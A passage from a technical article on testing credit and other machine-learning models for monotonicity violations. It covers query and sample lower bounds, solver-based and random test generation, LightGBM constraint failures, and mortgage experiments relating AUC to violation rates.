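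A tester can beat the estimate in step 5 by first spending some queries to find features that a region's conditions don't name, then changing those features freely. This works with about d^(1/4) queries against a simpler construction with one layer of conditions, and with about d^(1/3) against two layers. The d^(1/3) bound was the best lower bound before 2025. Chen, Chen and colleagues added more layers and made all regions share one secret feature, so that the tester gains nothing by checking the same features again in another region. With 2ℓ layers, the tester needs about d^(1/2 − 1/(4ℓ+2)) queries, which is d^0.4 for four layers and d^0.48 for 24.

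Each extra layer also leaves fewer applicants inside the regions, so the faulty functions get closer to monotone as the bound improves. A month later, Minzer removed this weakness by combining many copies of a function. The combined function takes a bundle of applicants, runs the original on each, and returns yes if the original approved everyone in at least one of several fixed groups. The combination is monotone if the original is, but otherwise it is wrong by a fixed amount, even if the original is only slightly wrong.

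For a credit model with 100 features, √d is only 10, so this lower bound is no obstacle. It does rule out any method that works for every model and needs far fewer than √d queries when d is very large, such as log d.

Adapting does help with a looser rule called *unateness*, under which each feature must always push the output in one direction, but the tester doesn't know which. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues, testers who fix their queries in advance and never reject a unate function need about d queries, while adaptive testers need about d^(2/3). This rule would suit a lender who expects a feature to have a consistent effect but has no view about its direction.

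### When the tester cannot choose the inputs

An outside researcher may have only a log of past applications and the model's decisions on them. In *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Sample-Based Testing and Learning of k-Monotone Functions*, Black (2026) showed that a tester needs exp(Ω(min(√d/ε, d))) examples if the inputs are random, with every combination of features equally likely. The Ω means "at least a constant times", and the unknown constant is in the exponent. The bound is close to the best possible, because a tester can learn the function from a similar number of examples and check whether the learned function is close to monotone.

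Black's proof also compares a monotone recipe with a faulty one. It uses applicants who have between d/2 and d/2 + ε√d favourable features, roughly a fraction ε of all inputs. It defines the regions using about 2^(√d/ε) random conditions, each involving about √d/ε features. An applicant belongs to a region if they meet its condition and no other.

Two applicants in different regions can never form a violation. If one had all the favourable features of the other, that applicant would meet both regions' conditions and so belong to neither region. The monotone recipe can therefore flip one coin per region and give everyone in it the same answer. The faulty recipe flips a separate coin for every applicant, which creates violations throughout each region. A single example from a region looks like a coin flip under either recipe, so the tester learns nothing until two examples fall in the same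 region. The number of examples this takes is about the square root of the number of regions, for the same reason that a shared birthday is likely among only 23 people. That number is still exponential in √d/ε. A tester who can choose inputs avoids the problem by changing one feature of an applicant.

The tester needs even more examples if it must never reject a monotone function. It then has to find a violation, which requires two examples where one applicant has every favourable feature that the other has. For each feature, three of the four combinations of values fit this order, so two random applicants fit it with probability (3/4)^d. Among 1,000 random applicants with 10 features, about 56,000 pairs would fit the order in one direction or the other. With 100 features, the expected number of such pairs is 0.0000003. Black concludes that the tester needs at least √(⅔ · (4/3)^d) examples,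 which is 1.4 million for 100 features, whatever the value of ε. In general the number is exp(Θ(d)), meaning the exponent grows in proportion to d.

| Tester's position | Number needed | For d = 100 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses pairs that differ in one feature | about d/ε is enough | 1,000 |
| Chooses pairs that differ in many features | about √d/ε² is enough | 1,000 |
| Has random examples and must never reject a monotone function | at least √(⅔ · (4/3)^d); about √(2^d/ε) is enough | 1.4 million to 4 × 10^15 |
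| Has random examples and may sometimes reject a monotone function | at least exp(c · min(√d/ε, d)) | e^(100c) |

All these figures except the 1.4 million leave out constants, which can change them greatly. In the last row, the tester would need at least 22,000 examples if c were 0.1, but the bound would be below 3 if c were 0.01. Black's proof does not resolve this for credit models because its construction assumes that ε√d is at least 48,600, which for ε = 0.1 means more than 200 billion features. The theorem describes how quickly the number of examples needed grows, but it gives no usable number for 100 features.

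*Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) studies a position between these extremes, in which the tester draws a large pool of real inputs and may query only those. This is the situation in medical diagnosis, for example, where researchers can test any patient on file for a disease but can't ask whether the same patient would have it with a different family history. Some properties still take few queries to test this way. The number needed to check that the "yes" answers along a line form at most k intervals, for instance, does not grow with k. But a pool doesn't help much with monotonicity if the tester must never reject a monotone function. The pool has to contain a comparable pair, so Black's minimum of 1.4 million applies to its size. A credit model can score invented applicants, but repayment records, like medical records, exist only for real people.

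### From yes/no functions to credit models

Choosing inputs also helps when testing real models. A tester who can query the model can make up any number of pairs of applicants who differ only in income, whereas a log of applications with dozens of features may contain no such pair.

These theorems give every combination of features the same weight, including combinations that no real applicant has. A fault that affects most real applicants could therefore occupy a negligible share of the 2^d inputs, and a model could be 10% from monotone only because of combinations that never occur. *Downsampling for Testing and Learning in Product Distributions* (Harms and Yoshida, 2020) relaxes this assumption with a tester that works when the distribution of inputs is unknown, as long as samples can be drawn from it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method uses d^(5/6)/ε^(4/3) queries and (d/ε)³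 samples. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 queries and a billion samples, down from 10^21 samples in earlier work. The features must still vary independently, which income and debt do not. The 3/n bound doesn't require this, only that the test pairs be drawn independently.

Restricting features to yes/no values matters less. Black and colleagues showed that slightly more than √d/ε² queries are enough when the features are numbers, however many values each can take, provided again that they are independent. For each feature it raises, their procedure picks a random power of two and then a random increase below it. Small and large increases therefore both come up often, which makes the procedure less likely to miss a narrow dip in the output.

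In these theorems, scores are harder to test than yes/no decisions. *Isoperimetric Inequalities for Real-Valued Functions with Applications to Monotonicity Testing* (Black, Kalemaj and Raskhodnikova, 2020) covers functions with r possible outputs. For yes/no features and a fixed ε, a tester who fixes the queries in advance and never rejects a monotone function needs about r√d or d queries, whichever is smaller. With 100 features, changing many at once therefore loses its advantage once the model can return ten different scores. If the features are numeric too, with m possible values each, Harms and Yoshida cite a bound of about d · log m/ε, which is around 10,000 queries for 100 features with 1,000 values each and ε = 0.1.

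All these results assume that the same input always gives the same output. A model with some randomness can violate a rule by chance, and repayment outcomes are even noisier.

The theorems also cover the worst possible functions, so the number of queries they prove sufficient is enough for any real model that meets the other assumptions, though it may be more than that model needs. The lower bounds are less relevant because they come from functions with secret features and random regions, which no lender would set out to build. Some real models are far easier to test. If the tester knows that a score is a weighted sum of d yes/no features, as in a simple scorecard, then each feature has the same effect for every applicant. The tester can score one applicant, change each feature in turn, and prove whether the model is monotone with d + 1 queries, or 101 queries for 100 features. This shortcut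 does not work for a large collection of decision trees, which is one reason testers use directed searches for rare violations.

### Allowing a few violations

A lender may accept a model that occasionally breaks a rule, but the edge tester rejects a model at the first violation it finds. A *tolerant* tester must accept functions within a small distance ε₁ of monotone and reject those at a larger distance ε₂ or more. This is much harder than distinguishing monotone functions from those far from monotone. Pallavoor, Raskhodnikova and Waingarten (2019), in *Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions*, gave a method that estimates the distance to within a factor of about √d, using a number of queries polynomial in d. With 100 features, that factor is 10 before constants and logarithms, so the method might not distinguish a distance of 1% from one of 10%. They also proved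 that no method that chooses all its queries in advance, and makes only polynomially many, can do significantly better.

Tolerating a small violation rate is easier, because the tester only has to count violations. If 5,000 random pairs include no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. With one violation, the bound is about 4.7/5,000, or 0.09%, and with two it is about 6.3/5,000, or 0.13%. A lender that sets a limit of 0.1% and allows up to two violations in the sample therefore needs about 6,300 tests, compared with about 3,000 if it rejects the model after a single violation.

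## Experiments on finding violations

Random test pairs easily miss rare violations, so testers looking for them try to choose pairs more carefully. Sharma and Wehrheim compared three ways of generating pairs on the same 90 models.

### Random pairs and spread-out pairs

In *property-based testing*, the tester writes down a property that a program must have, and a tool checks it on random inputs. The best-known tool is QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes wrote for Haskell in 2000. Sharma and Wehrheim used Hypothesis, its counterpart for Python. For a monotonicity rule, Hypothesis generates an applicant and a second one with equal or higher values for the features in the rule and the same values for all the others. It then compares the model's two outputs.

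*Adaptive random testing* also generates random pairs, but it spreads them out, because a test that closely resembles one the model has already passed is unlikely to reveal anything new. The tester starts with a set of random pairs. To add another, they generate a pool of candidates, measure each candidate's distance to the nearest pair in the set, and keep the one with the largest distance.

This requires a distance between pairs of applicants. Write Euc for the ordinary straight-line distance between two applicants and m for the midpoint of a pair. Sharma and Wehrheim's distance between the pairs (x, x′) and (z, z′) is

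½ · |Euc(x, x′) − Euc(z, z′)| + ½ · Euc(m(x, x′), m(z, z′)).

Two pairs are far apart if one involves a much larger change than the other, or if they lie in different regions of the input space. Suppose income rises from 30 to 40 (in thousands of dollars) in one pair and from 60 to 64 in another, with everything else the same in both. The sizes of the changes differ by 6 and the midpoints by 27. The distance is the sum of half of each difference, or 3 + 13.5 = 16.5.

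The formula ignores the direction of the change, which can hide a violation. In the loan tree from the first section, one pair might raise the income from 29 to 31 at a contract length of 10, and another might raise the contract length from 9 to 11 at an income of 30. Both changes have size 2 and both midpoints are at income 30 and contract 10, so the distance between the pairs is zero. Adaptive random testing would treat the second pair as a repeat of the first. But the first pair passes, with a medium loan both times, while in the second the loan drops from high to medium. (Sharma and Wehrheim describe their distance as a metric, which would require different pairs to be more than zero apart. This example shows that it isn't one.)

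### Asking a solver for a violation

Sharma and Wehrheim's own method, *verification-based testing*, builds a simple copy of the model and searches the copy systematically. It has five steps:

1. Query the model on a set of inputs and record its answers. Sharma and Wehrheim generated 90% of these inputs at random and took the rest from the training data.
2. Fit a decision tree to the answers. The tree imitates the model, so the true labels play no part.
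3. Translate the tree into logical conditions, add conditions that describe a violation, and give them all to an SMT solver. This is a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions or proves that none exist. Sharma and Wehrheim used one called Z3.
4. If the solver finds a violation in the tree, try the same pair on the real model. If the model breaks the rule too, stop.
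5. If it doesn't, add the model's answers for that pair to the data, fit a new tree and return to step 3.

The loan tree is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it is the copy, and the tester wants to know whether it is weakly monotone in contract length. Write c and i for the contract length and income of one applicant, and c′ and i′ for those of the other. The solver receives these conditions for the first applicant, and the same ones for the second:

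- if c < 10 and i < 30, there is no loan;
- if c < 10 and i ≥ 30, the loan is high;
- if c ≥ 10 and i < 50, the loan is medium;
- if c ≥ 10 and i ≥ 50, the loan is high.

Three more conditions describe a violation: c ≤ c′, i = i′, and the first applicant's loan is larger than the second's.

The two applicants can fall under the tree's four conditions in 16 ways, and the loan gets smaller in five of them. Two of the five would need an income to be on both sides of a threshold. These are the drop from high to none with both contracts below 10, and the drop from high to medium with both at 10 or more. Another two would need the contract to get shorter. The only case left is the drop from high to medium when the contract goes from below 10 to 10 or more, which happens at every income of at least 30 and below 50. Z3 returned an income of 30 with contracts of 9 and 10.

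A pair that breaks the rule in the tree often satisfies it on the real model, because the tree is an imperfect copy. Fitting a new tree after each such pair would be slow, so Sharma and Wehrheim first collect more candidates in two ways. They forbid a value the solver has just used. If the first contract may not be 9, the solver returns 8, then 7. They also reverse one of the conditions that led an applicant through the tree, which moves the search to different branches. In the loan tree, reversing conditions finds nothing new, because every violation follows the same two branches. In the experiments, forbidding values usually gave a higher proportion of real violations for weak monotonicity, and reversing conditions did so for strong monotonicity.

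If the solver proves that the tree has no violations, the method stops, even though the real model may still have some. This happened with only 7 of the 90 models.

A tester who has a model's weights could give the model itself to a solver, but this may take too long. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) classifies the problem for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, as co-NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. A decision tree with a few hundred branches is much easier to search.

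### The 90 models

Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine algorithms on each of ten public datasets of 205 to 32,561 records. Eight of the algorithms were ordinary ones from scikit-learn, a popular Python library. The ninth was LightGBM, trained with constraints that should have made its models monotone. For each dataset, they chose a group of two to ten features and tested the weak group rule. They capped each method at about 1,000 tests per model and repeated every experiment ten times. The table gives the number of models, out of ten per algorithm, in which each method found a violation.

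| Algorithm | Property-based | Adaptive random | Verification-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Support vector machine | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Neural network | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Random forest | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| AdaBoost | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Gradient boosting | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| LightGBM with constraints | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 68 |

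All these violations are genuine, because every method confirms them on the real model. The totals are minimums, since nobody knows how many of the 90 models were monotone. The two random methods found violations in nine models that verification-based testing missed, which brings the total to 77. Only two of the 77 were LightGBM models, so 75 of the 80 models trained without constraints violated their rule at least once.

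Verification-based testing was also the fastest method on all 90 models, even including the time to fit the trees. It also needed the fewest test pairs, but that count excludes the queries used to fit the first tree. A tester who pays a vendor for each query would have to include them, which would make the advantage smaller.

The nine models it missed were trained on two datasets, six on ERA and three on ESL. Models trained on these datasets had accuracy below 62% even on the training data, and below 30% for ERA. Sharma and Wehrheim suggest that when data are this hard to learn from, a decision tree generalises differently from the model it is meant to copy, so the solver searches the wrong places. Random testing doesn't depend on a copy, so it makes sense to run it too.

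### Why the logistic regressions failed

Logistic regression is the simplest model in the table and a traditional choice for credit scoring, so it may be surprising that 8 out of 10 of these models failed. (The true number is at least nine, because the random methods found a violation in the ERA model.) The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

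p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

A higher sum s always gives a higher probability. Raising feature i by δ changes the sum by wᵢδ, whatever the applicant's other features are. The probability is therefore monotone in feature i exactly when wᵢ is not negative. A group rule holds exactly when this is true of every feature in the group, so one negative weight breaks it.

Weights often have the wrong sign when features move together. The weight on one feature measures its effect with all the others held fixed, which is hard to estimate from data in which the features rarely vary separately. If two features are almost identical, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 give nearly the same predictions as weights of 0.9 and −0.1, and small chance variations in the data determine which pair training produces. Larger groups of features are more likely to include at least one wrong sign. If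 each weight independently had a 90% chance of the expected sign, all the weights in a group of ten would have it only 35% of the time.

The expected sign could also be wrong. Sharma and Wehrheim chose the features partly from their own assumptions about each subject, so some of these failures may be faults in the rule rather than the model.

Property-based testing found violations in only six of the ten models, even though a wrong sign affects every applicant's score. Two aspects of the experiment could explain this. The tests compared predicted classes rather than probabilities, so a fall in the probability counted only if it changed the class. The tests could also raise several features at once, which can hide a negative weight. For example, with weights of 0.8 and −0.1, raising both features by 1 increases the sum by 0.7.

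This analysis applies to models with two classes. With more than two, the model has a separate set of weights for each class, and raising a feature moves the prediction towards the classes where its weight is largest. Whether the model follows the rule then depends on whether the feature's weights increase in the same order as the classes.

### Models that broke their own constraints

The two LightGBM violations were hard to find. On average, verification-based testing needed 35 new trees for the model trained on the Automobile dataset and 18 for the one trained on Auto-MPG. It needed ten or fewer for most other models. Sharma and Wehrheim don't explain how models trained to be monotone could break the rule, but LightGBM's public records and those of similar libraries contain some clues.

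LightGBM's monotone constraints fail under some settings. In September 2020, a user named maurever reported a constrained model whose predictions went up and down, in *Monotone constraint with Quantile distribution does not work correctly*. A maintainer confirmed that the constraint breaks when LightGBM predicts a quantile or minimises the mean absolute error. Under these settings, LightGBM recalculates the values at the ends of each tree after building it, adjusting each value independently of the others. But these settings are for predicting numbers, and Sharma and Wehrheim trained models to predict classes.

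A more likely cause is the number of classes. When there are more than two, such libraries usually build separate trees for each class and predict the class with the highest score. A constraint can make every score rise with a feature without making the predicted class rise. Suppose increasing the feature raises the score for "low" from 1 to 3 and the score for "high" from 2 to 2.5. This satisfies the constraint, but the prediction drops from "high" to "low".

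For this reason or a similar one, scikit-learn's code for *Fast Gradient Boosting decision trees for classification and regression* does not allow monotonicity constraints with more than two classes. A reply in *Monotonicity constraints in the multinomial case*, a discussion on the XGBoost library's forum, explains that the constraint applies to the score each tree produces.

Nobody has shown that picking the class with the highest score caused the two violations. This explanation requires models with more than two classes, which is plausible for fuel economy because it can take many values. It is easy to test by comparing the class scores with the predicted class. If the score for each class obeys the constraint but the predicted class does not, the trees are working as designed and the violation comes from picking the highest score.

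Lax enforcement of the monotone constraints within the trees seems less likely. In *Less restrictive monotone constraints* (August 2019), LightGBM contributor CharlesAuguste described the library as "too strict" in enforcing them.

A finished model still needs testing even if it was trained with a constraint. Another library, H2O, supports constraints only for certain kinds of outcome. According to its documentation for *monotone_constraints*, it can also check that the trees are consistent with the constraints, but this check is off by default.

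### Searching for violations of other rules

Only the last few conditions in the solver query depend on the rule. To test whether an applicant's sex alone can change a decision, the tester keeps the conditions that describe the tree and asks the solver for two applicants who differ only in sex but receive different decisions.

In *MLCheck*, Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021) built a general tool on this principle. The user writes a precondition and a postcondition, as in Nomos, and the tool constructs the query. It can use a neural network instead of a decision tree as its copy of the model. They used it to test fairness rules on models trained on German Credit and on Adult, a dataset for predicting incomes.

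*Property-Driven Black-Box Testing of Numeric Functions* (Sharma, Melnikov and colleagues, 2023) extended MLCheck to models that return numbers. MLCheck and property-based testing were used to test four learned functions, each of which combines several numbers into one, against 11 rules, including monotonicity and the rule that the order of the inputs must not matter. Of the 44 combinations of function and rule, MLCheck found violations in 30, including all 22 in which property-based testing found them. For monotonicity, MLCheck found violations in all four functions and property-based testing in three. The difference was largest for additivity, the rule that the output for a sum of inputs must equal the sum of their outputs, where MLCheck found three violations and property-based testing found one.

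### Measuring the size of a violation

A solver stops at the first violation that the real model confirms, even if it is trivial. A lender choosing between several models may care more about how large the violations are. *Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) searches for the largest violation near a real applicant.

They start from a real record x₀ and plot the model's score as one or more features change along a straight line. If v is the direction of the line and t the distance along it, the plot shows f(x₀ + tv). These plots are examples of *diagnostic curves*. To measure how far a curve is from monotone, Inouye and colleagues find the monotone curve h that fits it best and add up the remaining gaps. With squared gaps, the measure is

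U = min over monotone h of ∫ (f(x₀ + tv) − h(t))² dt.

Suppose a model returns scores of 94, 91 and 95 at incomes of $40,000, $45,000 and $50,000. The closest scores that never fall as income rises are 92.5, 92.5 and 95, and the squared gaps between the two sets of scores add up to 4.5. If the middle score were 84 instead of 91, the closest scores would be 89, 89 and 95, and the total would be 50. A test that only records passes and failures would record the same result for both dips.

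The search looks for the direction with the largest U. It starts with the worst single feature, then tries mixing in others, two features at a time, up to a limit that keeps the plot readable. On a random forest, it found a curve that scored 0.0016, while the best of 10,000 random directions scored 0.0007. Inouye and colleagues also created artificial models whose worst direction they knew, and the search found it in at least 97% of cases.

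Inouye and colleagues then trained a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a neural network on German loan applications. All three were right about 62% of the time, so a lender could not choose between them on accuracy. For each model, they changed one feature at a time for 100 random applicants and looked for the least monotone score curve. The worst curves for the two tree-based models were nearly monotone, while the neural network's was far from it. The standard plots they selected by how much the score varied did not show this difference. A lender who wants monotone scores would therefore have a reason to reject the network, although all three models had low accuracy.

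When several features change at once, a model's score can rise and fall without violating a monotonicity rule. Suppose a model scores a couple by the larger of their two incomes, a score that is monotone in both. If one income falls from $60,000 to $20,000 while the other rises from $20,000 to $60,000, the score drops until the incomes are equal and then recovers. To test a group rule, the tester must restrict the search to directions in which every feature in the group moves the same way and all other features stay fixed.

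### Research in 2025 and 2026

More recently, Isychev and colleagues developed a lazy version of Nomos, which skips model calls that cannot change a test's result. It found as many violations as the original and was typically 33% faster. Like the original, it draws its test cases at random, so rare violations remain hard to find.

Researchers also search learned copies of other kinds of software for faults. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) examines a method that learns how a program moves between states and checks this learned copy against rules. The benchmarks are 77 models of network protocols and of controllers built into devices. The paper stresses that a tester can never be sure a learned copy is correct without strong assumptions, such as a limit on the number of states. The method therefore looks for faults while the copy is still incomplete,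 as verification-based testing does with its trees.

Neither work compares solvers with random search on the kind of models lenders use, so the experiment with 90 models is still the most direct evidence about the three methods.

### Applicants who could not exist

A solver accepts any values that satisfy its conditions, even if they describe someone who could not exist. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) studies models whose output jumps back and forth when the input changes slightly. One of its examples, from a model that detects breast cancer, is a tumour whose radius has a standard error of −0.6. A standard error can't be negative, so no patient could have this record.

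Random inputs have the same problem. The same study drew 10,000 random points for each of ten models from the whole range of possible inputs, and between 0.61% and 35.45% of the points showed violations of monotonicity. Because the points came from the whole range, these figures don't show how many real cases would be affected. Sharma and Wehrheim's finding that 75 of 80 unconstrained models broke their rule doesn't show this either, because a single pair of unlikely applicants is enough for a model to count as breaking it.

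Testers can avoid many impossible applicants by starting from real records, as both Nomos and Inouye and colleagues do. But this can miss violations. For example, if the tester takes the bank's five real applicants and only lengthens their contracts, no loan gets smaller, so the loan tree passes. To find the fault, the tester must also shorten contracts. The applicant with an income of 39 and a contract of 11 gets a medium loan, but would get a high loan with a contract of 9.

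Changing a real record can also produce an unrealistic one. Inouye and colleagues give the example of a person with a high income who also receives social security benefits. To avoid such cases, they estimate how common each combination of features is in the training data and cut off the curve where the combinations become too rare.

*Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) presents AITEST, a tool that generates new applicants resembling the training data. It learns the distribution of each feature and how some features depend on others. For instance, it can draw a salary from the usual range for an applicant's level of education. The user can add constraints or override the learned ones.

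The constraints that AITEST learns link categories to each other and to numbers, but not two numbers to each other, so the user would have to exclude applicants who are too young for their years of employment. In verification-based testing, the tester can add such a constraint to the solver query, for example that age minus years of employment must be at least 16. The solver then has to find a different violation that meets this constraint or prove that the tree contains none.

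Constraints learned from data can also exclude real people. Saha and colleagues give a married person under 20 as an example of an unrealistic applicant, because the training data contained none. But some people marry at 19, and they may apply for loans. The model also wasn't trained on any such applicants, and violations are especially likely where data are missing.

A lender's applicants can change too. Inouye and colleagues consider a bank that has lent only to people with high incomes and now wants to lend to people with low incomes. Constraints learned from its old customers would keep the tests from covering the new ones. It is safer to exclude only impossible inputs and to report separately how many violations involve applicants like those the lender has already seen.

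## Experiments on credit models

Lenders usually choose between credit models by AUC. Zhihao Ying, Anthony Bellotti, Dave Towey and Joseph Breeden used American mortgages to test whether the models with the highest AUC also obey the rules a lender would expect. Bellotti, Ying and colleagues presented the first results at a conference in Edinburgh in 2023, in *Metamorphic Exploration for Machine Learning Validation and Model Selection*. Ying's doctoral thesis, *Addressing the Performance Challenges of Metamorphic Testing* (2024), gives the full tables. The journal version, *Metamorphic Testing and exploration for Machine Learning credit score models*, appeared in December 2025.

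### The mortgages, the rules and the models

Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from US lenders, publishes data on how borrowers repaid. Ying used 43,232 loans made in 2016, including 1,360 defaults, and 44,672 made in 2018, including 1,467 defaults. A loan counted as a default if, within three years, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind or the lender took over the property. Ying included the 2016 loans because their three years ended before the Covid-19 pandemic. Ying trained models on three quarters of each year's loans and tested them on the rest. The 2016 test set had 10,808 loans, including 340 defaults.

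One of the model's inputs is the borrower's credit score, a number from 300 to 850 that a credit bureau works out from past borrowing. Another is the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the property's value. Starting from each real loan in the test set, Ying made one of five changes, none of which should raise the PD:

- raise the credit score by 10%;
- lower the debt-to-income ratio by 10%;
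- lower the loan-to-value ratio by 10%;
- raise the credit score and lower the loan-to-value ratio, each by 10%;
- make all three changes at once.

Ying trained three types of model with scikit-learn. The neural networks were tiny, with one to three layers of one to five neurons each. The gradient boosting models had between 1 and 1,000 small decision trees, built one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The random forests averaged the predictions of up to 20,000 large trees, each grown on a random sample of the loans. Ying trained every model 100 times and averaged the results.

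The slides require the PD to fall, while the thesis also allows it to stay the same. The published numbers fit the thesis's version. A single boosted tree can return only a handful of different PDs, so many pairs must tie, yet both sources report no violations for it. The slides also label one row of results as the loan-to-value rule, but its numbers match the debt-to-income rule in the thesis. Their row for the combined rule matches the rule that changes all three features.

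The table gives the percentage of test loans on which each model broke a rule, adding together the small and large violations that Ying lists separately.

| Training data and model | AUC | Credit score | Debt-to-income | Loan-to-value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, neural network, 3 neurons | 0.728 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 3.22 | 0.12 |
| 2016, boosting, 10 trees | 0.712 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
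| 2016, boosting, 80 trees | 0.731 | 39.57 | 1.46 | 1.54 | 29.80 |
| 2016, boosting, 1,000 trees | 0.679 | 23.67 | 17.37 | 57.22 | 23.35 |
| 2016, random forest, 5,000 trees | 0.696 | 56.32 | 33.49 | 50.06 | 51.27 |
| 2018, neural network, 3 neurons | 0.759 | 0.08 | 1.67 | 3.50 | 0.05 |
| 2018, boosting, 10 trees | 0.733 | 0.18 | 1.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 2018, boosting, 80 trees | 0.759 | 0.69 | 2.56 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
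| 2018, boosting, 1,000 trees | 0.734 | 2.89 | 23.44 | 21.98 | 3.04 |
| 2018, random forest, 5,000 trees | 0.721 | 30.46 | 34.32 | 50.62 | 29.59 |

### Why 80 trees broke the credit-score rule so often

On the 2016 loans, the model with 80 trees had the highest AUC of any model, 0.731, so a lender choosing by AUC alone would have picked it. But a better credit score raised its PD in 39.57% of tests, compared with 0.04% for the model with 10 trees, which had an AUC of 0.712. For a model with 80 trees trained on the 2018 loans, the rate was only 0.69%. Testers therefore have to check each trained model, because a result for the same method may not hold when it is trained on other loans.

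The 2016 violation rate jumped from 1% with 20 trees to 26% with 30, and from 21% with 60 to 40% with 70. Boosting adds trees without changing the earlier ones, so at most ten new trees caused each jump. Ying does not explain the jumps, but a few trees that raise the PD for the very highest credit scores could cause them. A 10% increase takes every score of 773 or more past the maximum of 850, and Ying mentions no cap. A tree treats all scores above its highest threshold alike, so it would treat these impossible scores like the few real top scores. One fault at the top of the range could then produce violations for a large share of the test loans. A tester could check this by plotting the PD against the credit score, or by raising scores by 10 points instead of 10%.

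The rule may also be at fault in some cases. Ying describes a borrower with a credit score of 661 and an interest rate of 5.875%. When the test increased the score to 727 and left the interest rate, another input, unchanged, a model with 1,000 trees raised the PD from 15.0% to 17.7%. But lenders usually offer lower rates to people with better scores, so a real borrower who scored 727 and still paid 5.875% might have had another weakness that the lender knew about. If so, the higher PD could be correct, and the rule would need to adjust the rate along with the score.

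The sizes of these changes also need correcting, because Ying put three copies of each default into the training data to make up for how rare defaults are. This roughly triples the odds of default that a model learns. Dividing the odds by three turns the increase from 15.0% to 17.7% into one from about 5.6% to 6.7%. Ying calls a violation strong if the PD rises by at least one percentage point, and 24.82% of the tests on the 2016 model with 80 trees produced a strong violation. For a borrower of average risk, a one-point rise in the model's PD is about 0.4 points after correction. The correction doesn't affect whether a pair is a violation, because it preserves the order of the PDs.

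This model violated the rule that changes all three features less often than the credit-score rule (29.80% against 39.57%). Ying considers combined changes more realistic, but a drop in PD caused by the two ratios can hide a rise caused by the credit score.

### Model size and violations

Ying and the 2025 article both conclude that larger models tend to break rules more often. Most of the results fit this conclusion, but ties account for part of the pattern.

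Random forests broke the credit-score rule more often when they had more trees. On the 2016 loans, the violation rate rose from 3.21% with one tree to 42.45% with 50 and 56.32% with 5,000. Some of that increase occurred because fewer test pairs tied, and ties don't count as violations. Ying left scikit-learn's other settings unchanged, so each tree grew until it separated the loans in its sample that defaulted from those that didn't. A single tree therefore returns a probability of default (PD) of 0 or 1, and most test pairs tie. With 50 trees the PD moves in steps of two percentage points, and with thousands it can move by tiny amounts. The largest forests were still poor models by this test, since a better credit score raised the PD more often than not.

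Some of the smallest neural networks passed because their outputs did not depend on their inputs. Networks with three layers of one neuron had no violations on the 2016 loans, but their AUC averaged only 0.585, with a standard deviation of 0.112. The figures would be about the same if 60% of the training runs produced a network that gave everyone the same PD, which results in an AUC of 0.5, and the rest reached an AUC of about 0.72.

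The network with three neurons in one layer did much better, with nearly the same AUC as the best boosted model in both years and few violations. The number of violations depended on the random starting weights. Of 100 training runs, 85 produced no violations, but some of the others produced many. Ying therefore suggests training several networks and keeping one that passes.

### Whether accuracy could separate the models

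The AUC gap between 10 and 80 trees on the 2016 loans is 0.019. To judge whether that is more than luck, a lender needs the standard error of the AUC, which measures how much it would typically vary between test sets of the same size. Write A for the AUC, and d and n for the numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters in the test set. A standard approximation, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, is

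SE² = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (d · n),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With A = 0.731, d = 340 and n = 10,468, the standard error is 0.016. Almost all of it comes from the last term, which is close to (Q₂ − A²)/d after the division. The precision therefore depends mainly on the 340 defaults, and adding thousands more repaid loans would hardly improve it.

Ying's 100 repetitions don't measure this error. The AUC of the model with 80 trees had a standard deviation of less than 0.000001 across them, so they must all have used the same training and test loans. Drawing new test loans each time would have changed the AUC by about 0.01 or 0.02.

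If the lender tested the two models on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be 0.016 × √2, or about 0.022, and a gap of 0.019 would mean little. But both models scored the same loans, so a test set that happens to be easy raises both AUCs. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two AUCs, the standard error of the difference is

0.016 × √(2(1 − ρ)).

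That is 0.010 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.005 for ρ = 0.95. The correlation is probably high because the larger model contains the smaller one, so the gap between 10 and 80 trees is probably real. The gap between 60 and 80 trees is 0.001, far too small to detect even with ρ = 0.95, although the violation rate nearly doubles from 21.19% to 39.57%.

Koklev used a paired bootstrap, which estimates the correlation between the two models' AUCs from the data. It randomly draws loans from the test set with replacement, computes both models' AUCs on the same draw, and repeats this 1,000 times. The Give Me Some Credit test set has about 3,000 defaulters, so a single AUC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.004. Koklev's interval for the difference in AUC between two XGBoost models implies a standard error about a tenth as large.

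Violation rates are much easier to measure because every test loan counts, whether or not the borrower defaulted. With 10,808 loans, a rate of 39.57% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The test needs no repayment outcomes, so Bellotti and colleagues recommend it for monitoring models in use as well as choosing new ones.

### Choosing a model by its violations

Ying proposes two ways to use violation rates to choose a model. A lender can choose the model with the fewest violations among those whose AUC falls within the confidence interval of the best model's AUC. Or it can set a maximum violation rate and reject every model above it.

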